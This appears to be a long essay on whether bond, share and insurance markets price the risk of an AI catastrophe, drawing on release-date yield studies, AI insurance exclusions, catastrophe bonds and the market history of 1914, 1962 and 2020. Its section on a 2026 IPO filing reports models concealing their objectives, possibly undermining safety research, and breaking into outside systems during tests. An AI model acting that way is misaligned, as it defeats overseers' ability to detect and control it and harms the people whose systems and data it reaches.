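Bond yields seem to fall after closed AI models are released and rise after the release of open-weight models, which anyone can download. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2025) studied 24 closed releases and 23 open-weight ones, including Meta's Llama models and several from Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. Relative to their trend, 30-year yields were 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points lower fifteen trading days after a closed release than fifteen trading days before it. After an open-weight release, they were 0.11 to 0.15 points higher. The average effect across all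 47 releases was close to zero.

Inflation-protected yields followed the same pattern but moved less. Björkegren checked whether other differences between the open and closed models might explain the pattern, including their quality, how far they were behind the best model, and whether the open ones were Chinese. None of these differences separated the rises in yields from the falls as well as openness did. Metaculus forecasts moved by similar amounts around both kinds of release.

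This is hard to explain if investors care only about how fast the technology is improving. Faster growth should help the US government repay its debts whether or not anyone can download the model. The two explanations based on ownership fit better. A closed model's profits go mainly to its developer, while an open model lets many companies and their customers share the gains. Open models may also encourage more companies to borrow and invest, which would raise interest rates.

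The contrast between open and closed releases does not support the idea that fear of disaster lowered yields. Many people who worry about AI consider open models more dangerous because nobody can recall them after release. If investors feared a survivable disaster, yields should have fallen more after open releases. Instead they rose, although the VIX, an index of expected swings in share prices, also seems to have risen after open releases relative to closed ones. Investors might have feared extinction, which would raise yields, but the data give no reason to favor that explanation over ordinary borrowing.

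The evidence that yields fall after closed releases is stronger than the evidence that they rise after open ones. In some of Björkegren's checks, the rise could not be distinguished from the normal trend. Open and closed releases also came close together. Anthropic released Claude 2 on 11 July 2023 and Meta released Llama 2 a week later, so Björkegren had to divide much of the same month's yield changes between two opposite effects. With fewer than 50 releases, a few pairs like this could affect the estimates considerably.

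### Crowded dates and early movements

Thirty releases are also too few to rule out coincidence, and their windows overlap. Each window runs from 30 trading days before a release to 30 after, or 61 days in all, so the windows add up to about 1,830 trading days in a period of roughly 800. The average day falls in more than two windows, and in 2025 in nearly four. By then, almost every day was close to a release, which left few ordinary days for comparison. Andrews and Farboodi used a regression to separate the overlapping effects, but it can fully separate them only if every release has the same effect on yields.

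Three of the six release dates in 2023 were between 3 November and 6 December. Ten-year yields fell from nearly 5% in late October to below 4% at the end of the year, mainly because inflation was slowing and investors expected the Federal Reserve to cut interest rates. The permutation test spreads its random dates across the whole year, so it rarely puts three of them in a single decline like this one. The time-shift test keeps the real dates bunched together, which may be one reason its results are weaker. Another release date, 14 March 2023, came four days after the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, when investors were rushing to buy safe bonds.

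To check for this kind of coincidence, Andrews and Farboodi removed every combination of one, two or three dates from the 17 releases that brought the forecast forward. Yields still fell around the remaining releases, though removing certain pairs or trios made the results statistically insignificant. Yields also fell around these releases in 2022–23, 2024 and 2025 separately. The effect at longer maturities remained after they controlled for economic surprises, the tone of the news and expected share-price swings. Coincidence in a single month is therefore not enough to explain the pattern, though coincidences in a few months might be.

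The timing of the falls is more troubling, because yields began to drop 10 to 15 trading days before the average release. Some outsiders see models early. METR, for example, had a version of GPT-4.5 a week before the public did. But for early access to explain the drop, a few testers would have to influence one of the largest markets in the world, and trading volume in government bonds didn't change noticeably around releases. Laboratories also advertise and hint at new models, which could explain some of the early movement, but unrelated news could explain it just as well.

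Shorter windows include less unrelated news and mostly show smaller falls. PIMCO added up the changes in a long-term real forward rate on 43 release days and got a total fall of about one percentage point, or 0.02 points per release. Lustig, Kung and Paron found a fall of 0.066 points in ten-year yields over three days, but only for the 17 earlier releases. All of these studies found falls, but they rely on many of the same releases, so they don't independently confirm each other.

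It is also odd that yields didn't rise when AI progress seemed to disappoint. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the disappointing releases were still mildly good news. The probability on a different Metaculus question, about whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040, rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around the 13 releases that moved the main forecast later, compared with 1.3 points around the other 17. But almost all of those increases came in 2022 and 2023. By late 2023 the probability was above 95% and had little room to rise, so this explanation can't account for why yields behaved the same way over the next two years.

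## Whether AI companies' investors would bear the cost of a disaster

Government bond yields can reflect harm to a whole economy, but an AI company's share price reflects only the harm its owners pay for. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. If an AI system empties a stranger's bank account and no court makes the developer repay him, the developer's future profits and share price don't change.

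Courts can make companies pay for the damage they cause, but shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose only what they invested. Suppose a firm worth $500 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing $5 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $50 billion a year. Even if the courts take everything the firm has, its shareholders' expected loss is 1% of $500 billion, or $5 billion a year, and outsiders bear the other $45 billion.

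Now suppose a safety measure would halve the risk for $10 billion a year. It would prevent $25 billion of expected damage, so it is well worth the cost. But it would save the shareholders only $2.5 billion, so a manager acting solely for them would reject it.

Greater caution among investors wouldn't make them account for harm to outsiders. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) values an AI investment as E(X) − λσ(X), where E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) is how much the return varies, and λ is the investor's dislike of that variation. A higher λ gives more weight to the investor's own risk, but harm to outsiders affects neither E(X) nor σ(X) unless someone makes the company pay for it.

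The victims would probably collect much less than $500 billion. A company's market value consists largely of the profits investors expect, and those could disappear on the day of the disaster. Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, but its cash, short-term investments, available credit and proceeds from the share sale totaled less than $230 billion. Victims would also have to share whatever was left with the company's suppliers and lenders.

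Investors who own shares across the whole stock market would also lose money on their other shares. If $2 trillion of the $5 trillion fell on other listed companies, they would lose four times as much on those shares as on the AI firm, so they have a good reason to vote for the safety measure. But the AI firm's share price doesn't include those losses, because its shares are a claim only on its own profits.

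### How harm reaches shareholders

Lawsuits are the most direct way for investors to bear the cost of a disaster. Seven families sued AI developers in November 2025, claiming that chatbots had caused psychosis and encouraged suicide. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle copyright claims and that its insurance didn't cover the full amount. The settlement is less than 0.1% of the company's market value.

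Contracts can also move other people's losses to shareholders. Sellers reports that Anthropic has given some uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses, however large. Tomei and colleagues say AI companies offer unlimited indemnities to keep up sales. A customer with such a promise has less to fear from an accident because Anthropic's shareholders would bear more of the loss.

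Regulation can cost shareholders money before anyone is hurt. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that Anthropic may delay, restrict or cancel a model that needs more testing, and that this could weaken its competitive position. By the end of November, Anthropic had delayed training its next model and asked for mandatory checks on AI (Sellers, *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?*, 2026). Shareholders can also lose money if customers stop trusting a model, since many can quickly cut their use of it.

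Shareholders can also lose money from an accident at another company. Anthropic warns that a serious incident involving any leading AI system could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring "sweeping regulatory responses" (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Suppose a government responds to a rival's accident by stopping all sales of advanced AI for a year. If this delays every payment to shareholders by a year, the share price falls by 6.5% at a discount rate of 7%. Anthropic would lose about $115 billion in value, more than 75 times the copyright settlement, and would still have to pay its computing bills.

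The risk of an industry-wide shutdown gives shareholders a reason to care about safety across the industry, but only a weak reason to pay for it. If five developers are equally dangerous, one that halves its own risk reduces the risk of a shutdown by only a tenth, and the other four get the same benefit for free.

### Ninety-three pages of risks

Anthropic's share filing of 26 October 2026 devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks. SpaceX's risk section took up 38 of more than 250 pages. Anthropic's section has 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*.

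In the best-known sentence of its SEC filing, Anthropic reports concerns, some of them within the company, that advanced AI without proper safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes another passage, where the company warns that AI systems might "take harmful actions independently and at scale". Anthropic lists misalignment, badly specified goals and self-preservation as possible causes. It also admits that its safeguards are incomplete and that people have already got around some of them.

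Anthropic also warns that it may fail to notice a problem. Its models write much of its code and do a growing share of its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could weaken the work meant to detect it. Models have also become better at concealing their objectives, and Anthropic says its ability to measure alignment may decline as a result (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

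Some of this has already happened on a small scale. Mills reports that four Anthropic models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model found a password, gained administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings and read someone's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight.

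The filing describes these dangers as costs to Anthropic, as a prospectus is meant to. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) wants the company to publish a second document about harms to everyone else. He and Oxfam have compiled a register of 103 AI risks, with examples such as an algorithm that wrongly flagged people in the Netherlands for fraud. He also points out that such harms might one day cost the shareholders money. Anthropic already has some duty to outsiders because it is a public benefit corporation, a type of company that must balance its owners' interests against the public's.

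### Do the warnings inform anyone?

American law gives companies a strong reason to list every danger they can think of. People who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the filing leaves out an important fact, without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Warning of a danger makes it harder for them to accuse the company of hiding it. Jay Ritter, who studies public offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

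The warning about extinction is especially unhelpful to investors. Anthropic doesn't say in the warning how likely extinction is, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Even a precise number wouldn't help an investor choose between Anthropic's shares and another company's, since extinction would make both worthless, and it wouldn't help in a lawsuit, since no shareholder would be alive to sue.

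The warnings reduce Anthropic's exposure to shareholders' lawsuits, but they can also help people harmed by its AI sue. Someone injured by an AI system usually has to show that the developer could have foreseen the harm, and the filing makes this easier. *Anthropic warns its AI could end humanity* (Lucas, 2026) predicts that lawyers will cite the filing's statements about existential risk. Anthropic itself tells investors that its public statements about AI's dangers "may be used against us in litigation".

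Before the filing, The State of AI argued that talk of extinction had few consequences for Anthropic until its officers and directors had to sign a document about it. Anthropic repeated the warning in the filing, which is decent evidence that its leaders mean it, but not that they are right. Investors who had followed Anthropic already knew its leaders' views.

Investors learn more from the reports of actual incidents. American courts have ruled that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as merely possible when it has already happened, so Anthropic had good reason to disclose the break-ins. Investors can compare these incidents with those at other developers and watch whether they become more frequent. In general, investors seem to learn from companies' risk sections. John Campbell and colleagues found in 2014 that American companies' risk sections largely matched the risks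 they faced, and that the companies' share prices reflected the information.

### Why insurers struggle with AI

Insurance could make a company's risks easier to see, because an insurer has to put a price on them. Insurers normally start from past losses. If one house in a thousand burns down each year and a house costs $300,000 to rebuild, the average loss is $300 per house per year, and the insurer adds something for its expenses, capital and profit. AI Frontiers points out that AI has no stable record of this kind. Last year's claims came from models that could do much less than current ones.

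Claims may also come all at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1% yearly chance of losing $1 million to an AI error. If the errors are unrelated, the insurer can expect to pay about $100 million a year and will very rarely pay more than $130 million. If all the companies use the same model and any failure affects all of them, the insurer has a 99% chance of paying nothing in a given year and a 1% chance of paying $10 billion. The average is still $100 million a year, but the insurer now needs $10 billion available to cover its claims.

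| | Unrelated errors | One shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly claims | $100 million | $100 million |
| Extra capital needed | about $30 million | $9.9 billion |
| Yearly cost of that capital at 10% | $3 million | $990 million |
| Premium per customer | about $10,300 | about $109,000 |

A company that expects to lose $10,000 a year on average is unlikely to pay $109,000 to insure against that loss. Losses in real portfolios are neither fully independent nor fully correlated, but Tomei and colleagues emphasise that many industries now build on the same few models, which could let one failure spread through all of them.

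No one could cover the largest losses. Reinsurers, which insure insurers, had around $750 billion of capital worldwide in 2025, about 15% of the $5 trillion in the example. In its filing, Anthropic says that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, and that its own policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*).

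### Insurers write AI out of their policies

Until recently, many companies were insured against AI accidents that insurers had never deliberately chosen to cover. A cyber policy might pay for a data breach involving an AI system because nothing in the policy excluded it. According to the law firm Fenwick, insurers are replacing this unintended cover with explicit cover or, more often, explicit exclusions.

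The most important exclusions come from the Insurance Services Office, a unit of the data company Verisk that writes standard wording for American insurers. PropertyCasualty360 (2025) described the new forms in October, and they took effect in January 2026. One removes cover for injury, property damage, and harms such as defamation caused by generative AI. Another does the same for a company's products and completed work, and a third removes cover only for harms such as defamation. The forms define generative AI as any system that learns from data and can create content or responses (Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*).

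Insurers don't have to use these forms, but Jones Day (2026), another law firm, expects many will. A lawyer told Insurance Journal that by July more insurers were asking state regulators for permission (*Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026).

The insurer W.R. Berkley went further by excluding any claim arising from anyone's use or development of AI from its directors', professional and fiduciary liability cover. Read literally, the exclusion could leave an accountant without cover because a client's chatbot had supplied a wrong figure. P&C Insurance Executive Intelligence reports that AIG, Great American, Hamilton and Philadelphia Indemnity have also filed exclusions.

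Some insurers sell separate AI policies instead. Armilla AI, which arranges cover through the Lloyd's of London market, raised its limit in January to $25 million per organisation (Armilla AI, 2026). Its policy covers risks such as defamatory output, mistakes by AI agents and damage to other people's property, up to $5 million per model (Armilla AI). A joint product with the insurer Chaucer offers $25 million or more of AI cover alongside $10 million of cyber cover, according to Insurance Business' *Chaucer, Armilla bet big on standalone AI coverage*.

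These limits suit a company whose chatbot gives bad advice, but Anthropic's copyright settlement was 60 times the $25 million limit. The insurer would also pay the same amount for an accident that caused $25 million in damage as for one that caused $5 trillion, so the premium contains almost no information about the worst cases.

Insurance exclusions change who pays for harm from AI without making AI safer. A business that has lost its cover can bear the risk itself, use less AI, or ask the developer for an indemnity. If enough customers insist on indemnities, the exclusions will move risk back to the developers' shareholders, up to the value of the company.

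### Bonds that pay out after an AI disaster

AI Frontiers' proposal for AI catastrophe bonds would raise money from investors instead of insurers. The developer sets up a separate legal entity, which sells the bonds and keeps the proceeds in safe assets. The developer pays bondholders an annual fee, called a coupon. If a defined disaster happens, the entity releases some or all of the money to cover the damage. Otherwise, bondholders get their money back when the bond matures.

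The hardest part to write is the trigger, which defines the disaster. A trigger based on court awards would track the developer's liability accurately, but victims might wait years for payment. One based on a measurable event, such as an AI gaining control of more than a set amount of resources, would pay quickly but might pay for the wrong events. A third type would pay when AI losses across the industry passed a threshold, which would avoid arguments about blame but weaken each developer's reason to be careful. The proposal suggests combining the first two, so that a measurable event would put the money in escrow and a court would later decide whether to release it.

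Hedge funds and specialist catastrophe funds are the most likely buyers of the bonds. AI Frontiers assumes they would expect to lose an average of 2% of their money a year and would want four to six times that amount on top, making the coupon 10% to 14%. If five leading developers each paid $10 million a year, the $50 million would cover the coupons on about $350 million to $500 million of bonds. The hope is to reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years, but even $5 billion is a thousandth of the damage in the example.

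The main objection is that an AI disaster would hurt bondholders when their other investments were also falling. Investors like ordinary catastrophe bonds because hurricanes rarely cause stock-market crashes. AI Frontiers replies that buyers could also bet against technology shares. If a put costs $1 a year and pays $20 in a crash, as in the earlier example, someone with $100 of bonds could buy five puts for $5 a year and recover the whole $100 in a crash. They would keep $7 a year from a 12% coupon after paying for the puts.

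This works if the disaster and the crash happen together. If the trigger is badly defined, bondholders could lose their money while share prices hardly move, or victims could get nothing after a real disaster. As an example of triggers failing to match losses, Tomei and colleagues cite the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed millions of computers in July 2024.

The bonds should also encourage safety, because developers with worse safety ratings would pay higher coupons. At the proposed size, this incentive would be tiny. Doubling Anthropic's payment from $10 million to $20 million would cost it less than 0.1% of one quarter's revenue.

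### Pricing a disaster that hasn't happened

Insurers have previously faced a danger with little useful loss history. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many of them stopped covering terrorism, and in 2002 Congress created a programme to restore the cover. Insurers must offer it, and the government pays 80% of an insurer's losses above a deductible, up to a national limit of $100 billion a year. If an insurer with a $2 billion deductible lost $5 billion, the government would pay $2.4 billion.

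The Treasury also describes hypothetical attacks and requires insurers to estimate what they would owe after each one. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes that the government run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks.

Insurers can estimate what an AI disaster would cost them even though nobody knows how likely one is. If an AI-assisted cyberattack cut off electricity to New York for two weeks, for example, each insurer could look up which customers are there and what their policies cover. Adding up their estimates might show that several insurers would owe more than they could pay. It would be just as useful to learn that they would owe almost nothing because AI exclusions had left the city's businesses to cover the losses.

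### Damages for near misses

Limited liability stops a court from collecting enough to cover the harm after a catastrophe. In 2024, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed that courts collect some of the money earlier, through punitive damages (damages beyond the victim's loss) for smaller accidents that could have been much worse.

Take the firm worth $500 billion again, and suppose it releases a system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $5 trillion of damage. The courts could never collect $4.5 trillion of that, so the expected damage that nobody would pay for is $450 million. Suppose the system also has a 1% chance of a near miss, an accident of a similar kind that costs its victims only $10 million. To make the firm bear the full expected cost, the court would add

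**punitive damages = expected uncollectable damage / chance of a near miss = $450 million / 0.01 = $45 billion**

The firm can pay $45 billion, and the prospect of paying it gives the firm a reason to make the system safer before releasing it. A court might apply this rule to incidents like the break-ins during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. Anyone who suffered a small loss could sue for it and ask for additional damages because the same behaviour might have brought down a hospital or a power grid.

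A court would first have to estimate the 1 in 10,000 risk, and two honest experts could differ by a factor of a hundred. An estimate a hundred times lower or higher would change the $45 billion to $450 million or $4.5 trillion. But courts that award only the $10 million already treat this risk as zero. A rough estimate could easily be closer to the truth, though one that is much too high could bankrupt a fairly safe company.

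American constitutional law is a further obstacle. The Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the victim's loss, and here they would be 4,500 times the loss. The court's test lets judges consider potential harm as well as actual harm, which gives Weil's argument some support, but probably not enough to justify a ratio that high.

Weil also wants developers to carry liability insurance, so that insurers would risk their own money when they judged a system's safety. But the Insurance Services Office introduced an exclusion for punitive damages alongside its AI exclusions, and some states already forbid insurers to cover punitive damages. Without insurance, shareholders would bear the damages directly, so they would still have a reason to be careful, but no insurer would independently judge the system's safety.

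### What prices would reveal

If AI catastrophe bonds were on sale, the coupon would depend on both how likely investors thought the trigger was and how much more valuable money would be to them if it happened. A 12% coupon could mean a 2% chance of a disaster that made money six times as valuable as usual, or a 4% chance of one that made it three times as valuable, so nobody could infer the probability from the coupon alone.

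Comparing coupons would be more informative. If two developers sold bonds with the same trigger, investors would be about equally poor whichever company caused the disaster, so a coupon of 14% on one bond and 10% on the other would suggest that investors considered the first developer about 40% more likely to cause a disaster. A sudden rise in every developer's coupon would show that investors had become more worried, though it might be unclear whether they expected more disasters or worse ones.

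AI Frontiers adds that if nobody would buy the bonds at a plausible price, the danger might be greater than developers and regulators had assumed. But investors might equally refuse to buy because they thought that the trigger was too vague, or that a $500 million market was too small to be worth studying.

A greater chance of extinction wouldn't widen the gap between the returns on catastrophe bonds and safe government bonds, so the coupons couldn't be used to estimate that chance. Insurance premiums wouldn't rise either, because nobody would be left to make a claim, and an exercise like Carpenter's would record no losses.

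Weil's damages could indirectly make share prices reflect the risk of extinction, because a court could include that risk when setting damages after a near miss. The price would then reflect the court's estimate of the risk rather than investors' own. But the damages quickly become too large to collect. If each of eight billion lives is valued at $10 million, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction represents $80 billion of expected harm. If the chance of a near miss is 1%, the damages would have to be $8 trillion to cover that expected harm, and the shareholders of a $500 billion firm could lose only a sixteenth of that.

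## Whether markets saw earlier catastrophes coming

No bond or court award yet puts a price on an AI disaster, so investors' views have to be inferred from ordinary share and bond prices. A lack of alarm in those prices is reassuring only if investors usually become alarmed before disasters. They did in the late 1930s but not in 1914, and in 2020 they reacted about a month after the danger became public.

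### Bond prices in the summer of 1914

In 1914 London was the world's largest capital market, and its investors held the debt of most of the powers about to fight. *Earning from History?* (Ferguson 2008) gives weekly yields on five governments' bonds. A Bosnian Serb assassinated the Austrian archduke Franz Ferdinand on 28 June.

| Government | 26 June | 10 July | 24 July | 31 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
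| Britain | 3.33% | 3.30% | 3.33% | 3.55% |
| France | 3.59% | 3.62% | 3.69% | 3.64% |
| Russia | 4.13% | 4.13% | 4.13% | 4.24% |
| Austria | 4.71% | 4.65% | 5.00% | 5.13% |
| Germany | 3.90% | 3.92% | 3.95% | 4.11% |

Almost four weeks after the assassination, only Austria's bond yield had risen much. Ferguson found no English newspaper that linked the Balkan crisis to financial trouble before 22 July 1914, when The Times did so on page 19. British yields then jumped from 3.33% to 3.55% in a single week. Because these bonds paid interest forever, that rise means their price fell by about 6%.

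Vienna's stock exchange closed on 27 July 1914, the other continental exchanges had closed by the 30th, and London and New York followed on the 31st. London reopened in January 1915, and New York lifted its last restrictions in April. While the exchanges were closed, people traded bonds in the street, and those scattered deals suggest that by the end of 1914 Austrian bonds had lost 23%, French bonds 13% and British bonds 9%. Someone who had sold these bonds short in early July was right, but he had no open exchange where he could buy them back, and the British government had allowed most debtors to postpone their payments.

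Other sensible bets on war lost money. The pound rose from $4.88 on 23 July to $6.25 on 4 August because frightened Europeans sold their American investments and brought the money home. A trader who had shorted the pound against the dollar, expecting it to fall because Britain was about to fight and America was not, would have lost 28%.

Investors before 1914 knew that a great war would hurt them, but they didn't expect one. Ferguson (2005), in *Political Risk and the International Bond Market*, quotes The Economist's prewar view that heavy government borrowing would obviously drive up interest rates. Ferguson (2006) found that political news had moved London bonds much less between 1881 and 1914 than in the four decades before. Crises over Morocco and the Balkans had passed without a general war, and investors who sold during each one would have regretted it.

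Ferguson concludes that calm markets show only that the recent past was peaceful. He may be right, but it is also possible that war was unlikely in June 1914 and investors were unlucky. In a comment published with Ferguson's 2008 paper, the economist Hélène Rey objected that he had only four cases and that each showed a different pattern.

By the 1930s investors had learned to watch for war. German bonds fell in London almost as soon as Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, and money was leaving London by early 1938, more than a year and a half before the war began. Many who saw it coming remembered 1914 and bought American shares, but British shares did better. From 1939 to 1948, British shares averaged 50% above their 1938 level, after inflation and including dividends, compared with 25% for American shares.

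Share prices also understated how bad things could get. *Armageddon and the Stock Market* (Burdekin and Siklos, 2022) notes that the main share indices in Poland and France fell by less than 25% from their peaks, although both countries were about to lose their independence.

### Share prices during the Cuban missile crisis

President Kennedy learned on 16 October 1962 that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. The public found out from his television address on the evening of Monday 22 October.

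| Trading day | News | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 22 October | Rumours about Cuba; Kennedy speaks after the market closes | −1.1% |
| Tuesday 23 October | First trading after the speech | −2.7% |
| Wednesday 24 October | The Soviet leader, Khrushchev, writes that he will not act rashly | +3.2% |
| Thursday 25 October | American bombers are on their second-highest alert, which the public doesn't know | −0.9% |
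| Friday 26 October | Kennedy privately doubts that diplomacy will work | −0.3% |
| Monday 29 October | First trading after Khrushchev agrees to withdraw the missiles | +2.2% |

The fall on Tuesday was less than half the 6.7% drop of 28 May that year, for which nobody has found a clear cause. Time reported that gold in London reached its highest price of 1962, but at $35.175 an ounce it was only 0.5% above the official price that central banks were defending. Futures on sugar, grain, copper and rubber rose. Yields on US government bonds barely moved.

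One explanation is that a trader gains nothing by being right about nuclear war. The Economist wrote that week that most investors had "simply sat tight", since no forecast would have been useful. The Billfold's *The Stock Market Isn't Worried About Nuclear War* (2017) quotes a Wall Street Journal columnist who described the same logic, that selling shares makes no sense if the only possibilities are that nothing happens or that there is a global nuclear war.

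This explains why nobody rushed to sell short, but not why ordinary owners kept their investments. As Rey notes, most economic models predict that people who expected the world to end would spend down their savings.

Perhaps investors thought war unlikely. The Market Monetarist's *The Cuban missile crisis never happened* (2014) suggests that they trusted each side's fear of retaliation to prevent an attack, and FEE's *Can You Short the Apocalypse?* (2017) takes up the same idea. The lack of a war doesn't show that they were right. Ferguson points out that they were missing important facts. For example, even Kennedy didn't know that Soviet troops in Cuba had short-range nuclear weapons they could have used against an American invasion. But investors did know they were in danger, because Kennedy had told them on television.

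The best evidence comes from comparing companies. Finer (2021), in *No Shock Waves Through Wall Street?*, located the headquarters of 601 listed American firms and reasoned that Soviet missiles would be aimed mainly at big cities. On 23 October, shares in firms based in the ten largest urban areas fell by 0.73 percentage points more than the rest, after adjusting for industry and other influences on returns. The gap was 0.99 points among larger firms, and it closed as the crisis ended. When Finer assigned firms to cities at random a thousand times, he very rarely got a gap that large.

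Investors therefore seem to have expected nuclear war to destroy some companies and spare others. Most Americans in a 1963 survey believed that the country could recover from such a war. Market prices in 1962 are thus evidence of how investors price a disaster they think is survivable, but they offer little evidence of how investors would price extinction.

The reaction looks small even for a survivable disaster. Finer used opinion polls and the number of earlier crises to estimate that people saw about a 9% chance of such a crisis ending in nuclear war, and put the fall in the whole market at 2.63%. If Kennedy's speech had raised the chance of war from zero to 9%, that fall would imply that investors expected war to cost shares only 29% of their value, before any risk premium.

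Finer's model accounts for the fear of war already in prices. Even on the optimistic assumption that war would halve survivors' consumption, the model matches the market only if investors' risk aversion was 2.0 or less, which is below the values of 3 and 4 that Barro used. Either investors underreacted, or they minded risk less than economists usually assume, or the people who set share prices were less worried than the people who answered polls.

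### Did fear of nuclear war reduce saving?

The interest-rate argument assumes that people who expect to die in a mass catastrophe will save less. The economist Joel Slemrod tested this in *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (1986) by comparing American private saving with the Doomsday Clock, on which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* shows how near it thinks the world is to catastrophe. Saving was lower when the clock was closer to midnight.

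Slemrod then compared rich countries, using polls that asked people whether a world war was likely. In his 1990 results, the private saving rate was about four percentage points lower in a country where an extra 10% of the population thought war was likely. In 1993 he and Bruce Russett published *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, which used survey answers from individual Americans.

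Finer also says they found a negative relationship between saving and the chance of nuclear war. This supports the account in the 2023 forum post by Chow and his co-authors over the one in their later paper, which reported that fearful Americans saved more.

The cross-country effect is too large to believe. Finer's figures imply that about 14% of American graduates expected a world war within five years in calm periods of the Cold War, and about 29% in tense ones. At Slemrod's rate, a swing of that size would change the saving rate by six percentage points. But the American household saving rate moved by less than two points between 1960 and 1964, which included the Berlin crisis, the Cuban crisis and the treaty restricting nuclear tests. The comparison covers only about 20 countries, so differences in pensions or taxes could easily be mistaken for an effect of fear.

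The Doomsday Clock is a crude measure of nuclear risk. It stood at seven minutes to midnight from 1960 until 1963, according to the list of settings in Burdekin and Siklos, so it did not move during the Cuban missile crisis. Between 1984 and 1991 it moved back from three minutes to seventeen, but American households saved less, even though lower risk would be expected to increase saving.

The survey of individuals avoids some of these problems but has others. Gloomy people may both expect war and see little point in saving, and people who have saved nothing may use the threat of nuclear war to justify it.

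Even if all three results are right, they may not apply to extinction. In the early 1960s, most Americans thought they had at most a 50% chance of surviving a nuclear war, but they also thought the country would recover. That is closer to expecting an early death than to expecting the end of the world. Slemrod's work is modest evidence that shared danger reduces saving, but it can't show the effect is large enough to move interest rates.

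Burdekin and Siklos cite a study that found more births than usual in states closer to Cuba nine months after the missile crisis, a sign that people there cared less about the future for a while. In Florida the increase was nearly 0.2 children per thousand women.

### The pandemic trade of 2020

China locked down Wuhan on 23 January 2020, and the World Health Organization declared an international emergency a week later. The S&P 500 then rose 3% to a record on 19 February, two days after Apple warned that the virus would reduce its sales.

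Prices fell sharply on Monday 24 February, after Italy found a large outbreak over the weekend. By 23 March the index had lost 34% of its value.

Investors had not ignored the virus completely. Stefano Ramelli and Alexander Wagner, in *Feverish Stock Price Reactions to COVID-19* (2020), found that shares of American companies with close ties to China were already doing worse than others in late January and February. As in 1962, investors distinguished between more and less exposed companies while the market as a whole stayed fairly calm. They seem to have expected the virus to disrupt supplies from China, but not to close restaurants in the United States soon afterward.

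Some people made a lot of money. The hedge-fund manager Bill Ackman spent $27 million on credit default swaps covering large groups of corporate bonds and made $2.6 billion, almost a hundred times his outlay. Like buyers of the Oracle swaps in 2026, he didn't have to wait for a default to profit. Universa, a fund that buys puts against crashes, reported a return of more than 3,600% for March on the money its clients had invested in that strategy. Wei Dai, a programmer who had long written about the dangers of AI, also reported large profits from puts.

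CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, had a similar hedge with Universa but gave it up shortly before the crash. Keeping it would have earned more than $1 billion.

The winners also had to sell quickly. On 23 March the US Federal Reserve promised to buy as many government bonds as necessary, and share prices began to recover. The S&P 500 passed its February record on 18 August, less than five months after its low. A put on the index with a strike price of 3,000 would have been worth 763 if exercised at the low of 2,237, but would have expired worthless in September because the index was by then above 3,300.

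Bonds were harder to predict, and even someone who had foreseen the pandemic could have lost money betting on interest rates. The yield on ten-year US government bonds fell from about 1.6% on 19 February to just over 0.5% on 9 March, as the theory of survivable disasters would suggest. It then more than doubled in nine days, because investors who needed cash were selling even their safest assets.

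### How much comfort to take from a calm market

The three episodes differ in how much warning investors had and in whether anyone could have collected on a bet.

| | Public warning before prices fell sharply | Could someone who foresaw it collect? | Resemblance to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1914 | About four weeks | With difficulty, because exchanges closed for months | Many earlier alarms had passed without a disaster |
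| 1962 | One night | From the panic, but probably not from a war | A new technology that might kill most people |
| 2020 | About a month | Yes, within weeks | Experts warned early about something that was growing fast |

The pandemic is the best precedent for anyone who expects AI to cause visible damage before it causes a catastrophe. Markets reacted slowly, but they stayed open, and cheap protection against losses paid very well. It's a poor precedent for a disaster in which computer systems fail or central banks can't help. An AI takeover with no warning would be more like the nuclear war that the Cuban missile crisis could have caused in 1962, and nobody knows how prices would have moved in that war.

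These cases are also a biased sample. William Nordhaus, commenting on Ferguson's paper, objected that it examined only wars that became enormous, and suggested looking at conflicts of every size, including border incidents and rumours. People remember that investors were calm in July 1914 and forget the many times they were calm and nothing happened. The SARS outbreak of 2003 and the Ebola epidemic of 2014 led to frightening forecasts, and investors who ignored those forecasts did well.

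LeCompte's *War and Stock Market Returns* describes research on six American wars, which found that shares rose at the outbreak of wars investors had expected and fell when war surprised them. With so few wars, the pattern may be chance, but it suggests that prices sometimes fall too far before an expected war.

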